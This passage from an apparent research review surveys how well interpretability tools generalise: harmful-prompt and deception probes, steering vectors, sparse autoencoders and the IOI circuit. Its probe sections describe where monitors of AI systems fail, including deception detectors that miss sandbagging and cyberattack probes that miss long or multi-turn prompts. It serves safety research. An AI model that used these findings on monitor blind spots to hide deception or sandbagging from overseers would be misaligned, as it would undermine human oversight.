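Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. Their figures don't fully establish this, because each new test set contains only one class. Accuracy on HarmBench, for example, is the share of its harmful prompts that score above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0, and in a new setting harmless prompts score around −4 and harmful ones around −1. The probe would then miss every harmful prompt, even though it ranks them all above the harmless ones. Moving the threshold to −2.5 would separate the two classes.

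The table rules out a perfect ranking of harmful prompts above harmless ones for the Gemma probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions. It flagged 10.2% of the Dolly prompts and no HarmBench prompts, so at least a tenth of the harmless prompts scored higher than every harmful one. The AUROC between the two sets could be anything up to about 0.90. In five of the six rows, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly prompts than of HarmBench prompts, which a shifted threshold alone can't explain.

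The training sets are a second problem. Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions come from different sources, and may differ in phrasing and subject as well as in harm. A probe that had learned only the style of one dataset would classify both almost perfectly, but might put a third dataset on either side of its threshold. The results on sanitised and paraphrased prompts support this explanation, since changing the phrasing moved the scores while the threshold stayed the same. But this would be a fault in the training data, and better-chosen examples might correct it.

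Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested how a probe ranks prompts separately from its decision threshold. For each of five models, he computed the difference between the average activations on 100 harmful AdvBench prompts and 100 harmless Alpaca prompts, and scored new prompts along that direction. He set the threshold to catch about 95% of harmful prompts. The main test used 70 pairs of similarly worded requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, such as deploying malware and analysing it for an authorised investigation.

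AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on broad data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. At the original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. On HarmBench, by contrast, the probes missed nearly everything. When new thresholds were chosen on some of the pairs and tested on others, the average error rate was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the threshold was a large part of the problem, but the probes had also become worse at ranking harmful requests above legitimate ones.

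Schwarz also trained probes on matched pairs for three of the models, and these probes did recover the distinction. The information was in the activations, but the earlier probes could fit AdvBench and Alpaca without using it. Text-only classifiers also did worse on the pairs, so the problem isn't specific to activations.

### Leaving out whole datasets

An obvious remedy is to train a probe on many datasets and test it on one left out of training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes this test for detectors of harmful and manipulative prompts. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, report that AUROC in that study was 0.08 to 0.16 lower than when the test prompts came from the training datasets. They add that SAE features that reveal a prompt's source dataset did not account for the gap, which counts against the idea that dataset-specific shortcuts fully explain it. Among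 ready-made text classifiers, one missed every directly harmful request, which it wasn't designed to catch, and another flagged 82% of the harmless prompts.

David and Fomin rank the harmful prompts from each dataset against one shared pool of harmless prompts, so they can compute an AUROC even for a dataset such as HarmBench, which has only harmful prompts. Their probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.81 on HarmBench without being trained on it. Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model detected only 7.5% or 29% of HarmBench prompts. The two studies used different layers and training data, so their results aren't directly comparable, but probes clearly don't have to miss nearly all HarmBench prompts.

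They then added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the activation at the end of the instruction. The Llama probe's AUROC on HarmBench rose to 0.91. The average gain across nine datasets was 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and only 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose probe was already close to the maximum. An instruction to sort the input into meaningless classes A and B worked about as well. The format of a classification task seems to bring the datasets' directions closer together, at least in Gemma. David and Fomin don't claim that the resulting probe detects harmfulness itself.

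### Deception probes

Deception is a harder target because it covers many kinds of behaviour. A common method, introduced by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025, presents the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. The method withholds the last few tokens of the statement from the probe, so the probe can't just rely on whether the statement is true. The original probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation).

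Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B and ten deception datasets. The probe's average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a dataset where the model is asked to convince someone of a lie, but 0.518 on sandbagging, about the same as guessing. It scored 0.374 on questions where the model is under pressure to contradict facts it knows, which means it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

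The researchers trained 2,000 probes to see which choices affected performance. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer, the training facts and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3%. So they wrote new pairs of instructions, some of them about particular kinds of deception such as concealment or exaggeration. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

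That last figure overstates how well the probes would work in practice, because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the test data. With 23 specialised pairs to choose from, some would look good by luck. The researchers recommend deciding which kind of deception matters and training for that. This seems sensible, but it doesn't help against a kind of deception that nobody expected.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether probes fail on new datasets because information is missing or because the probe uses a bad direction. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-played deception. Its AUROC was 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on a sandbagging dataset. They then trained probes on the new datasets using only the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations,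 the directions in which those activations vary most. These probes scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the components contained enough information.

A search using labelled examples from each new dataset found sets of 8 to 15 components that let a probe trained only on role-play transfer well, raising AUROC on the two hard datasets to 0.929 and 0.832. The components that the original probe relied on most did not have this effect. This shows that a transferable direction exists, but the search needed labels that a monitor would not have.

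Yoo and Skapars also tried to find the components without those labels. They had a language model describe the contrast between the training texts with the highest and lowest values on each component, then rate how likely that contrast was to apply elsewhere. Keeping the 19 best-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the label-based search on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only 25% on sandbagging. The result is promising, but it comes from one model and one training set.

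### Long prompts and conversations

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Many ordinary requests about programming and security look similar, and a deployed probe has to handle prompts of up to a million tokens. Training on prompts that long costs about 22 times as much, so the researchers wanted probes they could train on short prompts and use on long ones.

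The main difficulty was combining the scores of individual tokens. Averaging over a very long prompt dilutes the signal from any one passage. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but its weights still add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so it can also dilute the signal. Taking the highest score avoids dilution, but a longer prompt is more likely to contain a high score by chance. Kramár and colleagues' preferred design takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table gives error rates for several probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the prompt directly.

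| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Highest-scoring token | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Highest window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
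| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The windowed probe was trained only on short prompts, yet it did nearly as well on long ones as the probe that took more compute to train. This suggests that the way the probe combined evidence largely caused the earlier failure, rather than a limit of probing itself. Multi-turn conversations remained difficult, even though every probe's training data included similar ones. No detector was best on every kind of input.

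These figures depend on the thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues chose on validation data from different sources, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A different weighting would change the thresholds and perhaps the ranking of the probes. Probes can also be combined with a more expensive model. Sending only the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work.

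### A probe that kept its advantage

Some frozen probes still work when the data changes. Ravulapalli and colleagues used disagreement between the answer their probe read and the answer the model gave to predict when the model was wrong on the memory task. Their baseline was the model's own confidence, measured by how far its top answer was ahead of the next. On data like the training data, the probe's AUROC was higher than the baseline's by an average of 0.12 across six models. They then froze the probes and changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of distracting text. The average advantage was still 0.10, and it was positive in every model under each change.

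When they made two changes at once, the advantage remained in five models. In OLMoE-1B-7B, where the probe had hardly any advantage to begin with, it became a disadvantage of 0.08 or 0.15, depending on which changes were combined.

The design of the task may explain much of this success. The researchers paired nouns and actions at random for every prompt, so no word or style correlated with the right answer, and the probe had no easy shortcut to learn. Real datasets of harmful or deceptive text rarely have this property. The measure is also relative, so an advantage can remain even if the probe and the model's confidence both get worse.

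### Computing a steering vector

To compute steering vectors, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions, where one answer shows the behaviour of interest and the other doesn't. They recorded the activation a at the answer token, once with each answer, and averaged the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ [ a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋) ]

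Here x is a question, y₊ and y₋ are its two answers, and N is the number of questions. To steer, they added λv to the activation at the last token of a new question, with λ between −1.5 and 1.5. At each value of λ, they took the logit of the answer showing the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. Steerability is the slope of this difference against λ. If the difference is −1.0 at λ = −1, 0.5 at λ = 0 and 2.0 at λ = 1, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means steering towards the behaviour makes it less likely.

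### Inputs that respond in the opposite direction

Earlier work had mostly reported averages, but Tan and colleagues calculated the slope for each question in 40 datasets, which covered behaviours such as flattery and claims of self-awareness. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. The slopes varied widely even among questions from the dataset that produced the vector, and in several datasets nearly half were negative.

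Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same in 36 of these datasets. In Llama-2-7B, steering moved about a third of all questions the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. A random vector would be expected to move about half the wrong way, so steering did no better than that in the worst dataset. The average effect can still be positive if the questions that move the right way move further, so the average alone can hide these failures.

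Part of the variation came from the answer format rather than the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A as often as B, but some vectors still worked much better when that answer was A, and others when it was B.

They then changed the prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked well on the original prompts mostly still did, although the effect was weaker on average. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer less well when the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two kinds of prompt. This is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't normally do.

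Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on the changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Two models are limited evidence for this, and both answered the same multiple-choice questions, so they could share the same difficulties with the format. Tan and colleagues also computed a separate vector for each model, so the correlations compare how well the method works in each and don't show that a vector from one model works in the other.

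### Predicting which vectors will work

The activations used to compute a steering vector give some indication of how reliable it will be. Suppose the vector is the average of the activation differences from two pairs of examples. If the differences are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), the vector is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the vector is still (1, 0), but the cosine similarity is only 0.32, so the vector describes neither pair well.

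Braun and colleagues found that datasets with higher agreement of this kind had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Steering also tended to work better on datasets where the two groups of activations separated cleanly along the steering direction. In the least steerable datasets, the groups overlapped heavily. In a longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) attributes the failures to behaviours that a single straight direction can't represent well.

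Both predictors are useful because researchers can calculate them before any steering. But the evidence comes from one model and one multiple-choice format, and the training and test questions came from the same datasets. A vector could look coherent on its training data and still fail elsewhere, as the harmful-prompt probes did.

### Transfer across cues and datasets

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested transfer directly in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, using written reasoning instead of single answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. Models often chose that option without mentioning the cue in their reasoning. The researchers computed vectors from the difference between reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that didn't,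 then measured how much more often models mentioned the cue when steered with these vectors.

Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models tested. There, the share of responses that mentioned the professor rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on the BBH reasoning tasks and 6 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Steering had almost no effect in Gemma-3 4B. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the effect was small and mostly limited to GPQA.

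Where steering worked, the vector's source made little difference. Vectors computed from one of four cues worked about as well on the other three, and vectors from one dataset worked about as well on the others. Qwen vectors from MMLU and BBH had a positive effect on GPQA, though they had none on the datasets they came from. Four ways of constructing the vector, including one whose training target named no particular cue, gave increases of 24 to 28 points for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU. The effects on GPQA were small, so comparisons between cues are less certain there than on MMLU.

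With steering, Gemma-3 12B chose the suggested option on MMLU about as often as before (35% of the time, compared with 32%), but the share of those responses that failed to mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%. This suggests that the model didn't mention the cue more often just because steering had made it more influential, though it doesn't prove that the reasoning had become an accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

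These steering vectors were less sensitive to their training data than most of the probes. Similarly, Braun and colleagues computed vectors from seven styles of prompt and found that the vectors worked about equally well, even though they often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Perhaps the later layers respond to only part of a steering vector. In contrast, everything a probe's weights pick up, including the style of the text, goes into its score. None of these studies tests that explanation.

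## Do sparse autoencoders find features that the model uses?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of features without labels, so it could reveal properties that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe can find only properties that someone has labelled. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare the dictionary with, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Several recent studies have tested whether those scores can distinguish a meaningful dictionary from a meaningless one.

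### How an SAE breaks up an activation

SAEs depend on the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network can represent more features than its activation vectors have entries, because only a few features are present at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

x = Σ aⱼ fⱼ

Here x is the activation vector, fⱼ is the direction that stands for feature j, and aⱼ is how strongly that feature is present, which is zero for nearly all features. The SAE has to work out both the directions and the strengths from examples of x alone. It has an encoder and a decoder:

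z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent, and the function f sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction the SAE learned for one latent. The decoder adds up these directions, weighted by z, to get the reconstruction x̂. Many papers also call the latents "features", which assumes that each one corresponds to something in the model.

In the original design, f is a ReLU and training minimises

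L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The SAE can rebuild it exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ using two directions and 5λ using one, so training favours using one. If the model actually built the activation from two features, this is the wrong answer, but the reconstruction error can't be used to detect the mistake because it is zero in both cases.

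Newer designs control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each token, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs learn several nested dictionaries of different sizes. L0 is the average number of active latents per token.

### Four scores

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

EV = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

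It is 0 if the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect.

Automated interpretability tests whether a latent has a simple description. One language model reads the texts on which the latent is most active and writes a short description. A second model uses the description to predict which other texts activate the latent. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 texts that activated the latent and 50 that didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

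Sparse probing picks the k latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and trains a probe on those latents alone. If k is 1 and the probe is accurate, a single latent tracks the property.

Of the four scores, only the one for causal editing tests whether the model uses what the latents represent. The usual test is RAVEL. The researcher encodes the token "Paris" with the SAE, replaces the latents selected by a trained mask with their values for "Tokyo", and puts the decoded result back into the model. After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5.

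### SAEs on transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomisation test from the saliency-map literature to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of each. In the first, they replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. In the second, they randomised everything except the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. The third was the model before training. As a control, they ran the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by noise, drawn anew every time the token appeared.

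In the largest model, automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In most settings, the random versions' explained variance was also closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The random versions scored relatively low in the 70-million-parameter model, so interpretability scores became less informative as the models grew.

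Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained models from the random ones, the entropy of the tokens on which each latent was active. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models it tended to stay low, because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. Such a latent is easy to describe accurately, which would explain its high interpretability score. However, high entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, since the noise control had high entropy too.

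A random network can still pass on structure from its input. If x is a sparse combination of directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives a sparse combination of new directions. An SAE trained on a random network may therefore describe the activations correctly, but it would be a mistake to attribute its latents to what the network learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that these average scores can't establish that SAEs find anything more in trained models.

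Training also makes little difference to sparse probing accuracy. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with a model's own MLP neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, probing accuracy was 0.85 for the SAE, 0.83 for the neurons and 0.80 for a randomly initialised transformer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.88, 0.88 and 0.84. But the SAE's activations are sparser, and when Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active neurons per token, the neurons' accuracy in Gemma fell to 0.77.

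### Known features, mostly missed

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which matched the data. The researchers measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one.

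When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features at a similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four types of autoencoder now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. The other three found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is a problem for anyone looking for signs of unusual behaviour, which may depend on a rarely active feature.

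The exact percentages may not apply to language models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real data would be harder because its features are correlated. But their artificial data is more crowded, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions, whereas their main SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 160 latents active in 2,304 dimensions. On *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger synthetic test with correlated features, TopK again did best. At an L0 of 20, its average similarity to the true features was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three.

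### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines that could learn only part of what an ordinary SAE learns:

- The Frozen Decoder has random directions that never change. The SAE can learn only when to use each one.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder also starts with random directions, and each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
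- The Frozen Encoder responds to random patterns in the activations. It can learn a threshold for each latent and the direction to write, but not what to respond to.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
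| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline scores for the baselines and the trained SAE, respectively, are 0.87 and 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 for single-latent probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing. The 0.69 comes from the Frozen Decoder and the 0.73 from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, so no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all three measures. The Frozen Decoder was barely better at causal editing than doing nothing, and only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

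Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The baselines therefore don't match trained SAEs in general, but the gaps in probing are small enough to be worrying. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of random latents, some will track any given concept by chance.

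The Soft-Frozen Decoder, which did best at causal editing, is also less random than it sounds. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This leaves the decoder room to learn a good deal. A stricter version, which requires a similarity of 0.95 and so lowers that maximum from 0.6 to about 0.31, is more convincing. It still scored 0.68 on causal editing and 0.64 on single-latent probing.

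Results from the other two layers add little evidence about causal editing because even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, which left almost no success for the baselines to match.

Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen TopK SAEs also scored close to trained ones on Gemma, and concluded that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to real models. That conclusion doesn't follow, because by their own argument these scores can't show whether an SAE has found the true features.

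In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) partly defends sparse probing. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared each SAE's scores with how closely it matched the true features. For features that the SAEs were large enough to cover, the rank correlation with probing accuracy was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. But when probes used 16 latents, nearly every SAE was more than 99% accurate at detecting single features, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing accuracy can therefore be used to identify a poor SAE, but not to distinguish between good ones. Automated interpretability and causal editing need real text or a real model, so Chanin couldn't check them this way.

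Another common test, spurious correlation removal, did much worse. Researchers train a probe on biased data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, then measure how much of the bias disappears when they ablate the latents most associated with gender. Chanin built an SAE with the exact true features, and it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on the synthetic version of this test.

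### Different seeds, different latents

If SAEs recovered a model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on one MLP in Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

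By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but some unshared ones also had clear meanings. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, but the latent paired with it in the second SAE was unrelated.

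These results show that one SAE doesn't give a complete list of a model's features. The unshared latents may still correspond to real features, since two SAEs could each find a different set if the model has far more features than an SAE has latents. SAEs with the original ReLU design agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, but greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean they are more accurate.

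### Latents on new data

People usually name a latent after the texts that activate it, then rely on that name elsewhere. This fails if the latent doesn't activate on other texts that fit the name. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new texts resembling those that activated each latent in an SAE with a million latents. Most latents activated reliably on the new texts. But of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate their latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. These counts may understate the problem, because the study excluded rare latents and those that needed a long context. Wider SAEs had less reliable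 latents on average.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports one such failure. In an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, one latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, and its automatic description was "mentions of living rooms". When the test prompts were translated into French, its AUROC was only 0.64. The latent responded to the English phrase rather than the idea, but neither its original score nor its description showed this.

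Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes trained on SAE latents often transferred worse than ordinary linear probes on eight datasets with shifted test data. Removing latents that looked irrelevant helped only a little on two of the three tasks they examined, so shortcuts in the training data were probably not the main cause. On 113 datasets without a shift, adding SAE probes to the methods a researcher could choose from slightly lowered average performance.

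They found that weak baselines could make SAEs look better than they were. SAE probes that combined latents across all the tokens in a prompt beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also combined tokens.

SAEs did not help probes for harmful prompts transfer to new datasets. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained probes on HarmBench and Alpaca prompts and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks (text added to a harmful request to get past a model's refusal). They expected probes on a few SAE latents to transfer best, because they should have less room to learn irrelevant details. But probes on five or more latents, which did almost perfectly on the original data, transferred worse than ordinary linear probes, which remained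 close to perfect. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The linear probes succeeded here, whereas Wang and colleagues found that probes for harmful prompts collapsed. One likely reason for the difference is that the DeepMind team had removed formatting differences between the datasets and added harmless prompts that looked harmful. The team found the formatting differences by looking at SAE latents, so the SAEs may have helped the linear probes, which outperformed them.

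Linear probes don't always transfer better. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, 2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that showed whether a question could be answered from the given text. On SQuAD, the reading-comprehension dataset used to choose them, the best single latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. On four other datasets, the accuracy of both varied. Some latents did well on questions about celebrities, where the linear probe did badly, but those latents did poorly on yes-or-no questions.

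Heindrich and colleagues also found latents that worked well on the yes-or-no, celebrity and equation datasets individually, but these weren't the latents chosen on SQuAD. An SAE can therefore contain a useful latent that a search on a different dataset misses.

### The case for keeping SAEs

In a discussion of the DeepMind post, interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed what the probing results show about SAEs, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that transfer better than ordinary ones. The experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts, which could be false even if every latent were real. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. Both positions are reasonable, because the experiments can't show whether the dictionary was bad or a good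 dictionary was used badly.

Some uses of SAEs don't require a complete or unique dictionary. An investigator who wants ideas about a model's behaviour can test each idea separately, so a wrong latent wastes time but needn't lead to a wrong conclusion. An SAE helped in this way with one of the AuditBench model organisms. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as one useful way to divide up activations. The DeepMind team still sees value in SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour, but decided to make research on improving them a lower priority.

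Marks thinks SAEs are most valuable when no dataset isolates the unwanted concept. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender were correlated. They removed the latents that a person judged to be about gender, without needing examples that separated the two. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it first appeared.

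Another defence is that the problem lies in the encoder, not in the idea of a dictionary. An SAE's encoder computes all the latents in one step, while classical sparse coding runs a separate search for the best combination of directions for each activation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares the two on a toy problem with three features. The training data contained the first feature with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. On that missing pair, even an SAE trained with the correct answers failed, while sparse coding recovered all the features.

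It is unclear how much this would help with language models, whose true features are unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which use a more flexible encoder, on synthetic activations. These SAEs reconstructed the activations better by exploiting the overlap between features, but they did not learn the true features.

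## Does a circuit found on one set of prompts explain others?

Researchers find a circuit, like a probe, using a particular set of prompts, usually sentences built from a few templates. When they then call it the circuit for a task, they imply that it also explains prompts they haven't tried. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is a good case for checking this, because several groups have tested Wang and colleagues' 26 heads on new inputs.

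### Prompts that should defeat the circuit

Wang and colleagues had tested the full model, but not the circuit, on prompts in which both names occur twice, so that dropping the repeated name no longer works. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on such prompts too. One version added "Mary was happy" to the usual sentence, and a second added both that and "Mary sat on a bench". GPT-2 small still gave "Mary", the right answer, a higher logit than the other name, but by a smaller margin. The table shows the average logit difference over 200 prompts of each kind. The last column is for circuits that Nainani and colleagues extended to fit the new prompts.

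| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperformed the full model on the new prompts. Its faithfulness, measured here as the ratio of its logit difference to the full model's, rose from 0.90 to 1.29 and then to 2.59.

This happened because the test ablates every path outside the circuit. In the original prompts only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit includes paths into the Duplicate Token Heads from the second "John" and from no other name. On the new prompts, mean ablation therefore hides the second "Mary" from these heads, even though that repeat is what makes the prompts hard for the model. The circuit can detect only that "John" is repeated. One of the S-Inhibition Heads divides its attention about equally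 between the two repeated names in the full model, but gives "John" more than twice as much in the circuit. Someone who checked only whether the circuit gave the right name would have seen nearly perfect results and concluded that it explained the new prompts.

To find out how the model does solve them, Nainani and colleagues repeated the original search, which uses path patching (activation patching limited to a chosen route between components). The extended circuits use the same 26 heads and 110 edges as the original, plus 10 or 20 edges from the extra occurrences of "Mary". The added edges bring the circuits' logit differences to 77% and 79% of the model's.

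Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair in the sense that the finding transfers, since the heads keep their roles. But the original circuit fails as a reusable tool because, applied unchanged, it misrepresents the model's behaviour. How the model chooses between two repeated names also remains unclear. Both the model and the extended circuit did better when "Mary" came first, and one Previous Token Head attends mostly to whichever name came first.

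Name order and other details of format also affect the circuit on ordinary IOI prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt that a model answers correctly, and these circuits cluster by prompt format. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the same work shows that a Name Mover Head can keep its role while carrying quite different internal signals under different templates. A circuit computed over a mixture of templates may therefore not describe any single template exactly.

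### Failures that an average hides

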